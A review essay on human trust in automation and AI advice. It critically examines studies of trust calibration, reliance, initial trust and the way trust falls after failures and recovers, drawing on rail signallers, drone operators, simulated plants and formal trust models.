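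In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 adults in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment included scores for the likelihood of melanoma and for how dependable the prediction was. For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. Those who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus. The average accuracy estimate was 72%, and in four of the five experimental groups the average estimate did not differ significantly from the AI's actual accuracy on the cases shown.

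The match is less impressive than it sounds because an average can be right when most individuals are wrong, and the researchers suspect the match occurred by chance. They also found no evidence that participants' judgements became better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

Another of the study's results shows that a measure of calibration can mislead. Participants saw one of five sets of images, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. The set explained only about 7% of the variation in people's accuracy estimates, but about 33% of the variation in how far those estimates were from various measures of the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences between the sets. But suppose everyone had answered 72%. Their estimates would have been off by 12 points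 for a set on which the AI was 60% accurate and by 8 points for one on which it was 80% accurate. The set would have explained all of the variation in error even if no one had noticed a difference. The 7% is better evidence of what participants noticed because it describes variation in the estimates themselves.

### Rated trust and reliance

Ratings of trust predict reliance poorly. Patton collected 25 correlations between the two from published experiments and found an average of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, trust would account for about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. If both measures are normally distributed, about 55 out of 100 operators with above-average trust will also rely on the system more than average, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

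The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight of the 25 were negative. The highest came from an experiment with six participants. In their published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found a low average correlation.

Random measurement error weakens the observed correlation between trust and reliance, but it explains only part of why the correlation is low. Suppose that 80% of the variation in trust scores and 50% of the variation in reliance is real, and the rest is noise. The true correlation would then be the observed 0.15 divided by √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.24, which is still low.

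A better explanation is that reliance shouldn't always follow trust. Suppose an operator must answer yes or no and has no information except a system's advice. The operator does best by following the system every time, whether it is right 80% or 95% of the time. A well-calibrated operator would therefore trust the 95% system more but rely on both equally. Patton notes that people sometimes follow a system about as often as it is right, which is worse. An operator who followed the 80% system on a random 80% of cases and contradicted it on the rest would be right only 68% of the time.

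The correlations also compare different people, who may give different ratings for the same level of trust. Experiments that change a system's reliability avoid some of this problem. In those experiments, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Because both rose, the low correlation between people doesn't mean that trust is unrelated to use.

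In a US Army experiment reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once. They could hand each task to automation, which was 70% accurate in two of the five-minute trials and 90% accurate in the other two. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their scores on the Jian trust scale after each trial predicted how long they left it engaged, and its accuracy made no significant difference to use. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when they reported a higher workload.

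This is weak evidence that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would probably not have detected a correlation as small as Patton's average. Five minutes may also have been too short for participants to learn how accurate the automation was.

How much operators check an automated system might reflect their trust better than how much they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. However, the average comes from only three correlations, two from one study of 35 people and one from a study of six. She left out a fourth, from a study in which people who trusted the system more also asked for more information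 before deciding, arguing that clicking for information takes more effort than glancing. Including this fourth correlation would weaken the average to −0.14.

### Agreement with an AI as a measure of trust

Many studies of AI advice still count how often users agree with the AI and treat the result as a measure of trust, so they can't show when someone relied on a system they distrusted. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are different concepts.

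Agreement is a poor measure even of reliance. Suppose a factory inspector and an AI both sort parts into good and faulty, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of parts and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% even if the inspector never looks at the AI's answers. A researcher could measure reliance, though not trust, by recording the inspector's answers before and after the inspector sees the AI's and counting the changes.

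Benk and Sokol also object to measuring trust against correct answers when people don't yet know what all their options and goals are, though they accept that it works for well-defined problems. They describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, and the hiker follows it but slips and is hurt because that path has no trees for shelter. A study that checked whether the hiker had followed correct advice would record this as appropriate reliance, even though the hiker had mistakenly treated the shortest path as the best one. In the terms used here, the hiker trusted the system's reliability at finding short paths without asking whether a short path was what they needed.

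### Rail signallers and drone operators

Two studies of professional operators suggest that perceived reliability and wider judgements about a system can differ, though neither is conclusive. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets train routes from the timetable and decides which trains go first when some are late. Signallers can let it work, set a route before it does, disable it on part of the track or switch it off.

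A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. Signallers at the same workstation had almost identical traffic because the researcher observed them at the same time of day. Their behaviour still varied widely. They spent between 1% and 19% of the time intervening, and between 4% and 66% on activities unrelated to signalling. Afterwards, the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS".

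The signallers' ratings show that operators can use a system a great deal without thinking highly of it. Their overall trust in ARS was neutral on average. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, but only one chose not to use it.

Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less reported more trust in ARS. They also agreed more strongly that they could rely on it to function as it should, that they understood how it worked, and that they understood why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ on any of the three statements about competence. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical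 systems, contrary to most laboratory findings.

One reason to doubt this conclusion is that all the signallers used the same software. A statement that everyone agrees with, such as that ARS performs well in normal conditions, can't explain why some people intervene more than others. Laboratory experiments usually vary reliability, so they are more likely to find that it matters. Both results can be true if reliability strongly affects trust when systems differ in reliability, and understanding explains more of the differences among people who use the same system.

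The statistics are also fragile. Balfe and colleagues compared the groups on 19 statements for each of three activities (intervening, monitoring and quiet time), so about three of the 57 comparisons would come out significant by chance. Nine were significant, including seven for intervention and none for monitoring. That is more than chance would usually produce, but no single difference would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The results for understanding were only slightly stronger than those for reliance on ARS to function properly, so they don't really support ranking one above the other.

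The signallers also rated their own understanding, which nobody tested. One answer suggests that a generally favourable opinion of ARS influenced the others. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, but ARS does not show which route it is about to set, though signallers can query it by keyboard. If liking the system led them to rate its feedback more highly, it could also have raised their ratings of their own understanding.

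The second study changed a system's reliability directly. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues describe a US Army experiment in which 22 drone operators flew a one-hour simulated mission to find a high-value target. The operators also had to confirm or reject each alert from a new aid that flagged possible enemy armoured vehicles. For half of the operators, 10% of the alerts were false, and for the other half, 30% were. Afterwards, the operators completed both the Jian questionnaire and the Madsen and Gregor questionnaire.

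The researchers expected a large difference in trust, but average scores on both questionnaires were almost the same in the two groups. (The published t-value of 3.0 for the Jian scale is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.77 and was probably 0.30.) However, operators with the more accurate aid agreed more with two individual statements: that it analysed problems consistently, and that they believed it rather than themselves when uncertain.

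The operators may have noticed the difference in reliability without changing their overall trust. The second statement fits this interpretation poorly, because it concerns faith in the system and responses to it differed more than responses to the first. The differences could also be due to chance, since the questionnaires contained many statements and the researchers singled out these two. Recruitment problems during the COVID-19 pandemic left the experiment with 22 operators instead of the planned 34. With 11 in each group, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large effect the researchers expected.

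Wilson and colleagues also reported that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators, many of whom had been on duty for over 12 hours. That analysis divided 22 people into six groups averaging fewer than four each, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### One attitude with several grounds

The strongest evidence against there being two separate attitudes comes from the skin-lesion study. Ratings of trust in the AI's predictions correlated at 0.87 with estimates of their accuracy and at 0.93 with ratings of their trustworthiness. Ventura and colleagues concluded that participants could hardly tell the three apart.

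However, the study gave participants little reason to separate the two. They judged one system on one kind of task, and a wrong prediction harmed nobody. Until it snowed, the hospital's technician would also have given similar answers about the drone's reliability and their trust in it.

An experiment could test this by varying the system's record and its conditions separately. One group of technicians would see a drone with a 90% success rate and another a drone with a 70% rate. Half of each group would consider a flight in familiar weather and the other half a flight in snow. Everyone would estimate the drone's past success rate and its chance of landing successfully this time, then say whether they would send the sample. If trust in reliability and confidence in the system differ, snow should lower people's willingness to send the sample without changing their estimate of the past rate.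 Varying the sample's value would show whether willingness depends on more than the chance of a successful landing.

One comparison in the skin-lesion study comes close to this. Some participants learned before they started that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's prediction. They differed from participants who received the least information in both their trust ratings and their accuracy estimates, so the two measures again moved together. But they had also seen example predictions, and they did not differ significantly from participants who saw similar examples without the warning, so the warning itself may have had no effect.

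Taken together, the data fit a single attitude with several grounds better than two separate attitudes. This agrees with Lee and See's view that trust rests on performance, process and purpose. Perceived reliability is one of the grounds and is usually closely related to trust. Lee and Moray found in 1994, however, that trust does separate statistically from operators' confidence in their own skill. If trust has several grounds, a general trust score can hide important disagreements between operators. Two technicians who both rate the drone 5 out of 7 may make opposite decisions in the snow, so a researcher who wants to predict those decisions has to ask about snow specifically.

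## What makes an operator trust a system at first?

Operators usually trust a system to some degree before they have seen it work. A technician who joins the hospital's drone team has watched none of its 300 landings. They may still expect the next flight to go well because a colleague praised the drone, because they used a similar one in their last job, or because they tend to trust machines. Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies in 2015 and traced trust to three sources: the operator's disposition, the situation, and what the operator has learned about the system.

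### Disposition, situation and learning

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general. In the doctoral thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020; not the Lee of Lee and See) lists gender, culture, age and personality among the causes of dispositional trust. Situational trust depends on outside circumstances, such as workload and risk, and on the operator's own state, such as mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Before first use, this knowledge comes from the system's reputation and the operator's experience of similar technology. During use, the system's performance and design start to change learned trust.

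A new hospital technician might start with a low opinion of gadgets, trust a drone less tonight because the sample it is carrying is irreplaceable, and trust it more because a similar drone worked well at another hospital. After a few weeks of flights, the drone's own landings would affect the technician's trust more than these initial influences.

The situation is the hardest of these sources to study, because it also affects reliance directly. Lee cites Riley's 1994 finding that risk and workload can influence the choice between automatic and manual control more than trust does.

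Age is a clearer example of disposition. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* describes an experiment on signals that automated vehicles display to people outside. Older participants rated their trust in the signals at 5.17 on average and younger ones at 4.29, a gap of more than one standard deviation. These were pedestrians, though, and an operator trained on a system knows far more about it than someone waiting to cross a road.

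Disposition may also affect how trust changes with experience. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people into types by how their trust develops, and predicts a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. Whether 70% is a good result depends on how common each type is. If 60% of people belonged to one type, guessing that type for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

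### How much each source matters

Characteristics of the automation and of the person both have moderate effects on trust, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). The paper combined 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

For the group comparisons, the researchers divided the difference in average trust by the spread of individual scores. The result was 0.53 for characteristics of the automation and 0.49 for characteristics of the person. If scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.53 means that about 70% of people in the more trusting group trust the system more than the average person in the other group does. There were too few studies of the environment to calculate a separate figure.

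Trust correlated more strongly with characteristics of the automation than with those of the person. The average correlations were 0.41 and 0.16, which correspond to about 17% and 3% of the variation in trust. The group comparisons, converted to the same scale, were much closer, at about 0.26 for the automation and 0.24 for the person.

Neither set of figures is a reliable ranking of the causes of trust. The size of a group difference depends on how different the experimenters made the groups. Comparing a perfect aid with one that is right half the time will produce a larger effect than comparing aids that are right 90% and 80% of the time. Correlations between two ratings may reflect only a generally favourable opinion of the system, as the rail signallers' answers may have done. The safest conclusion is that the characteristics of both the person and the machine matter, and that the machine's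 probably matter more.

### Trust before a track record

Operators often first hear about a system from other people. Lee and See include reputation and gossip in their model of trust, alongside the structure of the operator's organisation and the surrounding culture. A new technician might be influenced more by a story about the drone landing on the wrong roof than by its record, which they have never looked up.

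Training can have a similar effect. Lee describes a study by Körber and colleagues in which some drivers received an introduction that promoted trust in an automated driving system. These drivers relied on the system more than other drivers did and were less attentive. Both groups drove with the same automation, so the difference in behaviour came from the introduction.

Telling operators about a system's errors can raise their trust in it. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, some newcomers to an automated target recognition system learned how often it raised false alarms. They trusted it more than newcomers who had to work this out for themselves, and trust did not differ between a version with a low rate of false alarms and one with a high rate. Perhaps any figure is reassuring, or participants may have been right to trust the two versions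 equally, since the experimenters kept overall reliability constant and the version with more false alarms presumably missed fewer targets.

How a system presents its advice also affects how people receive it. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while more tentative wording appealed to submissive ones. The research measured acceptance, which is not quite the same as trust, but users were responding to wording, which is no guide to whether a recommendation is correct.

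People may also bring expectations about machines in general. Some earlier research suggested that people expect automation to be perfect, which would make them especially likely to abandon it after an error, but Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent findings contradict this. Before the pedestrians had any experience of the vehicle signals, their average trust was 4.75, a little above the middle of the scale, which fits a milder expectation.

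### Occupation and the kind of technology

Occupation could affect initial trust because people learn through their work what to expect from equipment and orders. Kennedy, Sibley and Coyne proposed in 2015 that military training leads soldiers to treat automation as a teammate and to expect too much of it at first. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) tested whether US Military Academy cadets would trust automation more than civilian students did, and whether the cadets' trust would decline less after failures. They also recruited adults with an average age of about 70, expecting them to trust automation more than the students did.

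About 150 participants read short stories about consumer electronics, banking, transport or health technology, and rated their trust in the technology. The stories varied in whether the technology worked well and whether it only gave information or also made decisions. In one story, a patient's pacemaker adjusted itself correctly for six months. In another, a rancher's weather radio warned him of a storm more than 500 miles away.

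Trust depended on the combination of the group, the kind of technology, how reliable it was and how much it decided, so a statement such as "cadets trust automation more" leaves out too much to be useful. The groups scored almost the same on a questionnaire about complacency towards everyday automation, with averages between 50.6 and 51.6 on a scale from 16 to 80. Their general attitudes were therefore a poor guide to how they would judge a particular device.

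However, the study is a weak test of whether occupation affects trust. The cadets' average age was 19.5, so few can have had much military experience, and the stories were about civilian products that participants never used. An officer who has operated a missile defence system for ten years could differ from a student in ways that a story about a weather radio would not show.

Differences in training and time pressure are further reasons to be careful about applying results from one occupation to another. Pak and colleagues cite Inagaki's argument that pilots receive more training than drivers, while drivers often have less time to react. The initial trust appropriate for a pilot may be too high for a driver who has had the car for a week. Many studies also don't recruit participants from the occupation they are about. Of the 127 studies in Hoff and Bashir's review, 31 tested aids for identifying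 friend or foe in combat, but Pak and colleagues observe that research meant to apply to the military has often relied on college students.

### Does faith come first or last?

Researchers disagree about which kind of judgement matters most when trust begins. In a theory published in 1994, Muir adapted Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's account of close relationships. In Muir's theory, operators first judge a machine's predictability, or how consistently it acts in a given situation. They then judge its dependability, or how far they can count on the machine as a whole. Finally, they develop faith, the expectation that the machine will cope in future with situations they have not observed.

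In a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated its pump on several scales. Faith best predicted their overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. This reverses the order that seems sensible for couples, who need time together before either can have much faith in the other. One explanation is that newcomers have not yet seen enough of the machine to judge how predictable it is.

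Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. They had to heat raw milk to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Hotter milk burned and was wasted, while cooler milk recirculated. Participants always controlled the heating by hand but could choose between manual and automatic control of the pump. They trained for at least eight sessions, then ran nine versions of the plant, most of which had faults in the pump or its display. Three participants let the main tank run empty and crashed the plant, so the analysis covered only the other nine participants.

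Dependability best predicted overall trust at all four points Lee examined. The table shows the share of the variation in trust between the nine participants that each rating explained on its own.

| Time of rating | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
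| After the last run of the fault-free plant | 69% | 90% | 52% |

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the version that Lee and colleagues published in 2021 as a failed replication. That label fairly describes the result, but it does not establish that dependability comes first. With nine people, the 45% for faith after first use is compatible with a true figure from about 0% to 85%, and the 90% for dependability is compatible with a true figure from about 59% to 98%.

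The wording of the questions may also have favoured dependability. The dependability question asked how far participants could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether they trusted it. The faith question asked whether the pump could cope with other conditions in the future. A strong correlation between answers to two similar questions is little evidence of how trust develops. Lee translated the questions from the original study, so their wording alone can't explain why the two experiments disagreed, unless the translation made the dependability and trust questions more similar.

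Both experiments have a deeper problem, which also arose with the rail signallers. If every newcomer had the same strong faith in the pump, faith could be the whole basis of their trust and still not predict why some trusted it more than others.

Lee suggests that people's relationship with automation had changed since Muir and Moray collected their data in the 1980s. The Tsukuba students left the pump in automatic mode about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original study. But they may have done so because they found manual control difficult. Lee also mentions cultural differences and uncertainty about the original simulation's settings. Some participants could not identify the faults that were supposed to affect their trust.

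In Lee and See's account, the beliefs behind trust depend on experience and available information, so they need not form in a fixed order. Operators have to start from a machine's purpose if they have only read what it is for, or from its performance if they have only watched it run. Lee's participants already had several kinds of information when they first switched the pump to automatic, because they had studied a detailed manual and practised controlling the pump by hand.

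A later experiment in Lee's thesis, with engineering students, supports this explanation. Dependability was again the best predictor at most points, but faith became the best predictor when participants felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. This makes sense if faith means expecting the pump to cope with new conditions, rather than believing without evidence, because someone who knows how a pump works has grounds for predicting what it will do in conditions they have not seen. This kind of faith is part of confidence in the system, and an operator can have it early if someone has explained the machine to them.

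### The effect of early reliability

Trust tends to grow when a new system works well. The pedestrians' average rating rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they experienced reliable signals. In Lee's first experiment, trust in the correctly functioning pump rose from about 78 to 82 out of 100 over four runs.

The effect on trust is less clear when a system starts badly and improves. For *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to judge which of two colours dominated a series of images, with recommendations from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust fell as expected in the group whose aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved. In a further experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust increased.

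*Most people dont trust automation*, a post by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the experiments, adds that trust was still falling when the aid had become perfect. It suggests that people who started with a useless aid may have learned to ignore it and so missed the improvement. Another explanation it offers is that they received no feedback on which answers were correct.

Without feedback, participants would have missed much of the aid's improvement. Suppose a participant working alone would choose the right colour 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. An aid that is right half the time will agree with them on 50% of images, and a perfect one on 70%. If they judge the perfect aid by their own eyes, it will still seem wrong on 30% of images. This could explain why trust was slow to recover, but not why it kept falling, since agreement would have risen.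 Participants whose aid started at 70% would have seen a smaller rise in agreement, from 58% to 70%, yet their trust increased. The idea that people stopped paying attention to a useless aid better explains why trust fell in one group and rose in the other.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the comparison between rising and falling reliability with 80 people, showing them the correct answer after every trial. Trust no longer fell, but it did not follow the aid's reliability either. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with a useless one. Both groups' aids were right 75% of the time overall, so the difference must have come from whether reliability rose or fell.

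The published analysis appears to overstate the evidence for that result by treating repeated scores from the same person as if they came from different people. On the least favourable assumption, the difference between the groups would still be significant, but only just (p of about 0.03 instead of below 0.001).

An earlier experiment without feedback, reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), found no lasting effect of early reliability. Average trust did not differ between the groups or change over time. Participants gave an answer before they saw the aid's recommendation and could then change it, which the researchers suspect altered how they judged the advice. The researchers also excluded 59 of their 139 recruits for being right less than 56.7% of the time on their own, which they took as a sign that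 these people were probably not trying. Some of them may have found the task hard and so needed the aid most.

Participants in that experiment did switch to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse, but they could have done this without noticing any change in the aid. When the participant who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a useless aid, the participant is wrong in only 30% of cases, compared with all cases when the aid is perfect. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch to a better aid's answer more often even if they trusted it no more.

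Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. Their comparison of aids that started at 50% and 70% reliability supports this. However, an aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, and few operators will receive one. Starting with a reliable aid also has a disadvantage. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people who started with a perfect aid ended with a worthless one, but their trust in it had not significantly declined.

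## How do failures lower trust, and how does it recover?

A failure usually lowers an operator's trust quickly. Trust recovers more slowly, over a run of successes, if the operator keeps using the system and sees those successes. How far trust falls depends on the operator's level of experience, the kind of mistake and whether it did any harm. Mathematical models of this process include one from a 1992 study of a simulated juice plant and one tested on simulated drones in 2020.

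### Faults in a juice plant

In 1992, Lee and Moray tracked operators' trust in a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They ran the plant 60 times over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each run. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly, but dropped a lot after pump faults on runs 26 and 40.

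In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several runs, including runs after those in which the faults occurred. According to Lee and See, trust falls and then recovers after a transient fault. During a continuous fault, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

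Lee and Moray first explained trust with a regression on two things: whether a fault had occurred in the current run, and how well the plant had performed, measured as its output divided by its input. That regression ignored everything that had happened before the current run, so they added terms for the previous one. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the resulting equation:

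T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust after run t, and φ₁ is the share of the previous run's trust that carries over.
- P(t) is the plant's performance in run t, and A₁ is how strongly performance affects trust.
- F(t) is the occurrence of a fault in run t, and A₂, which is negative, is how strongly a fault affects trust.
- φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous run's performance and faults still count.
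- a(t) is random variation.

The equation spreads the effect of a fault over several runs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that φ₁ is 0.8, φ₃ is 0.5, a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and performance does not change. After the next run, 1.6 of those points are still missing and the fault's delayed effect lowers trust by another 1, so trust is 2.6 points below where it would have been without the fault. The gap then shrinks by a fifth with each run and takes eight more runs to fall below half a point.

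*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, concludes from this model that only the one or two most recent experiences affect an operator's trust while they work. This is true only of direct effects, because older experiences shaped the trust that carries over from the previous run.

The equation does not easily explain why trust sometimes fails to recover fully. As long as φ₁ is below 1, the effect of a fault eventually disappears, and trust returns to its old level once performance does. But Lee and See report that in Lee and Moray's experiment, trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. They suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller worked. In the equation, a fault also lowers trust by the same number of points on an operator's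 fifth run as on their five-hundredth, which seems unlikely.

### Counting successes and failures

In a newer model, a failure lowers trust less when the operator has more experience. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) treats trust as a number from 0 to 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of probability curves. Two parameters, a and b, determine the curve's shape, and predicted trust is its mean, a/(a + b). Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to b. The starting values of a and b represent the operator's initial trust and how firmly they hold it.

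Suppose trust is a/(a + b), where each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. An operator with a = 8 and b = 2 has trust of 0.80. One failure raises b to 5, so trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. Twelve successes then raise a to 20 and return trust to 0.80. An operator with a = 80 and b = 20 also starts at 0.80, but the same failure lowers their trust only to 80/103, or about 0.78.

Experience makes the fall smaller but doesn't make the recovery quicker. The second operator's b is now 23, so a has to reach 92 to return trust to 0.80, which also takes 12 successes. At a trust of 0.80, a is four times as large as b, so a failure that adds 3 to b always takes 12 successes to offset. Higher trust takes longer to restore: an operator who starts at 0.90 needs 27 successes to make up for one failure, while one who starts at 0.50 needs only three.

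The model also implies that an operator who gives failures more weight than successes ends up trusting a system too little. With the invented weights, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at about 0.57, and trust in one that is right 95% of the time settles at about 0.86. If the weights were equal, trust would settle at the system's actual reliability.

Lee and See cite some evidence that trust drops rapidly once reliability falls below a certain level, though estimates of that level range from 60% to 90% and seem to depend on the system and its context. Guo and Yang's model has no such threshold. If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, long-run trust in the model falls fastest when reliability is near 100%. It falls from 1 to 0.75 as reliability drops from 100% to 90%, but only from 0.33 to 0.25 as reliability drops from 60% to 50%.

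Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones with a joystick while checking images for threats, which an automatic detector also flagged with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers gave the model the other 38 people's data, along with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

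The typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for Optimo, another existing model. The researchers had modified both existing models to use only the drones' performance. Optimo normally also uses the operator's interventions, so the comparison may understate how well it can predict trust.

An error of 0.072 is small, but the model depended on regular trust ratings from the person whose trust it was predicting. The error was 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. Most people's trust also stabilized as the experiment went on, so repeating the last known rating might have predicted the next few quite well. Guo and Yang did not compare their model with that method.

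The model fitted some participants poorly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types: those whose trust followed the model; "oscillators", whose trust swung widely; and "disbelievers", who consistently reported low trust. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, even though the detector was right at least 70% of the time.

Guo and Yang also assume that a system's reliability never changes. The experienced operator with a = 80 and b = 20 would need 20 failures in a row for trust to fall to 0.50. A real operator would probably decide much sooner that the system had broken, because 20 failures in a row are almost impossible if the system still works 80% of the time. The model therefore suits occasional errors by a stable system better than a permanent fault like a failed pump.

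### Are people biased against failures?

Many researchers believe that failures affect trust more than successes do, a pattern they call negativity bias. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated system succeeded 20 times and failed once or twice. Participants' trust fell sharply after the failures. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiment, in which 75 people used an aid that failed on 10% to 30% of trials.

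People are not necessarily biased if a failure lowers their trust more than a success raises it. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and an operator's trust neither rises nor falls overall. The system succeeds four times for every failure, so each failure must lower trust four times as much, on average, as each success raises it. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is nine to one.

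An operator who already trusts the system would lose more trust after a failure than they would gain after a success, even if they weighed both equally, because the failure is more surprising. In Guo and Yang's model with both weights set to 1 and starting values of a = 8 and b = 2, trust rises from 0.80 to about 0.82 after a success but falls to 0.73 after a failure.

When Guo and Yang fitted their model to people's ratings, the weight on failures was generally larger than the weight on successes. This is better evidence of a bias, since it suggests that people react to failures more strongly than the rarity of failures justifies. The conclusion depends on how accurate the model is.

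A rapid loss of trust can also be useful. According to the Eurocontrol review, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan argued that the abrupt loss of trust in their experiments made sense in an industrial plant. It could even be essential in a cockpit, where a fault may require the crew to act at once.

### Why some failures cost more trust

Failures differ in how they affect operators' trust, although Guo and Yang's model does not distinguish between them. A predictable error like the flow meter's lowers trust less than an unpredictable one. The apparent cause matters too. Lee and See cite research by Bisantz and Seong in which failures due to sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures.

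A 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, cited by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, found that operators lose more trust when automation fails on easy tasks than when it fails on difficult ones. This is reasonable if a system that gets easy cases wrong is also likely to get hard ones wrong. But tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. A drone may mistake a shadow for its landing pad, which no technician would do, and still hold its position in a crosswind better than any human pilot.

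Yang and colleagues tested whether the effect of an error on trust also depends on what the operator did. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick out the ones they had seen from pairs of similar images. In each of 40 trials, they chose an image, received an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid.

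A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. An incorrect one lowered trust slightly more when the first choice had been right, although that result was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect, because participants seemed to judge the aid against their own performance. The larger drop could also be another case of people losing more trust when an aid fails at an easy task, since a pair that a participant got right without help was probably easier.

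Incorrect recommendations also lowered trust more when the participant's final choice was wrong. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid has made the same error whether or not the participant follows it. They give the example of two identical patients. A diagnostic system wrongly tells both that their risk of colon cancer is very low. One insists on an examination anyway, and his doctors find growths and remove them in time. The other skips the examination and develops cancer. Both have the same evidence that the system is unreliable, but only the second was harmed by its mistake.

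Some of this effect may arise because participants chose whether to follow the aid. Those who followed a wrong recommendation may have trusted it more to begin with, so they had more trust to lose. If outcome bias is real, though, an operator who catches a system's errors before they do damage may continue to trust it too much, because errors that cause no harm would lower trust less.

Serious consequences seem to matter outside the laboratory as well. The Eurocontrol review reports some evidence that air traffic controllers care whether their equipment works rather than thinking in terms of "trusting" it, and that they will not use a tool again if it fails in a critical way. In her simulated milk plant, Jieun Lee found that the occurrence and type of failures had relatively small effects on trust. She suggests that people pay more attention to whether a failure is relevant to a critical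 risk than to its type.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms give operators a reason to doubt a warning system when it sounds, and missed dangers give them a reason to doubt it when it is silent. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake.

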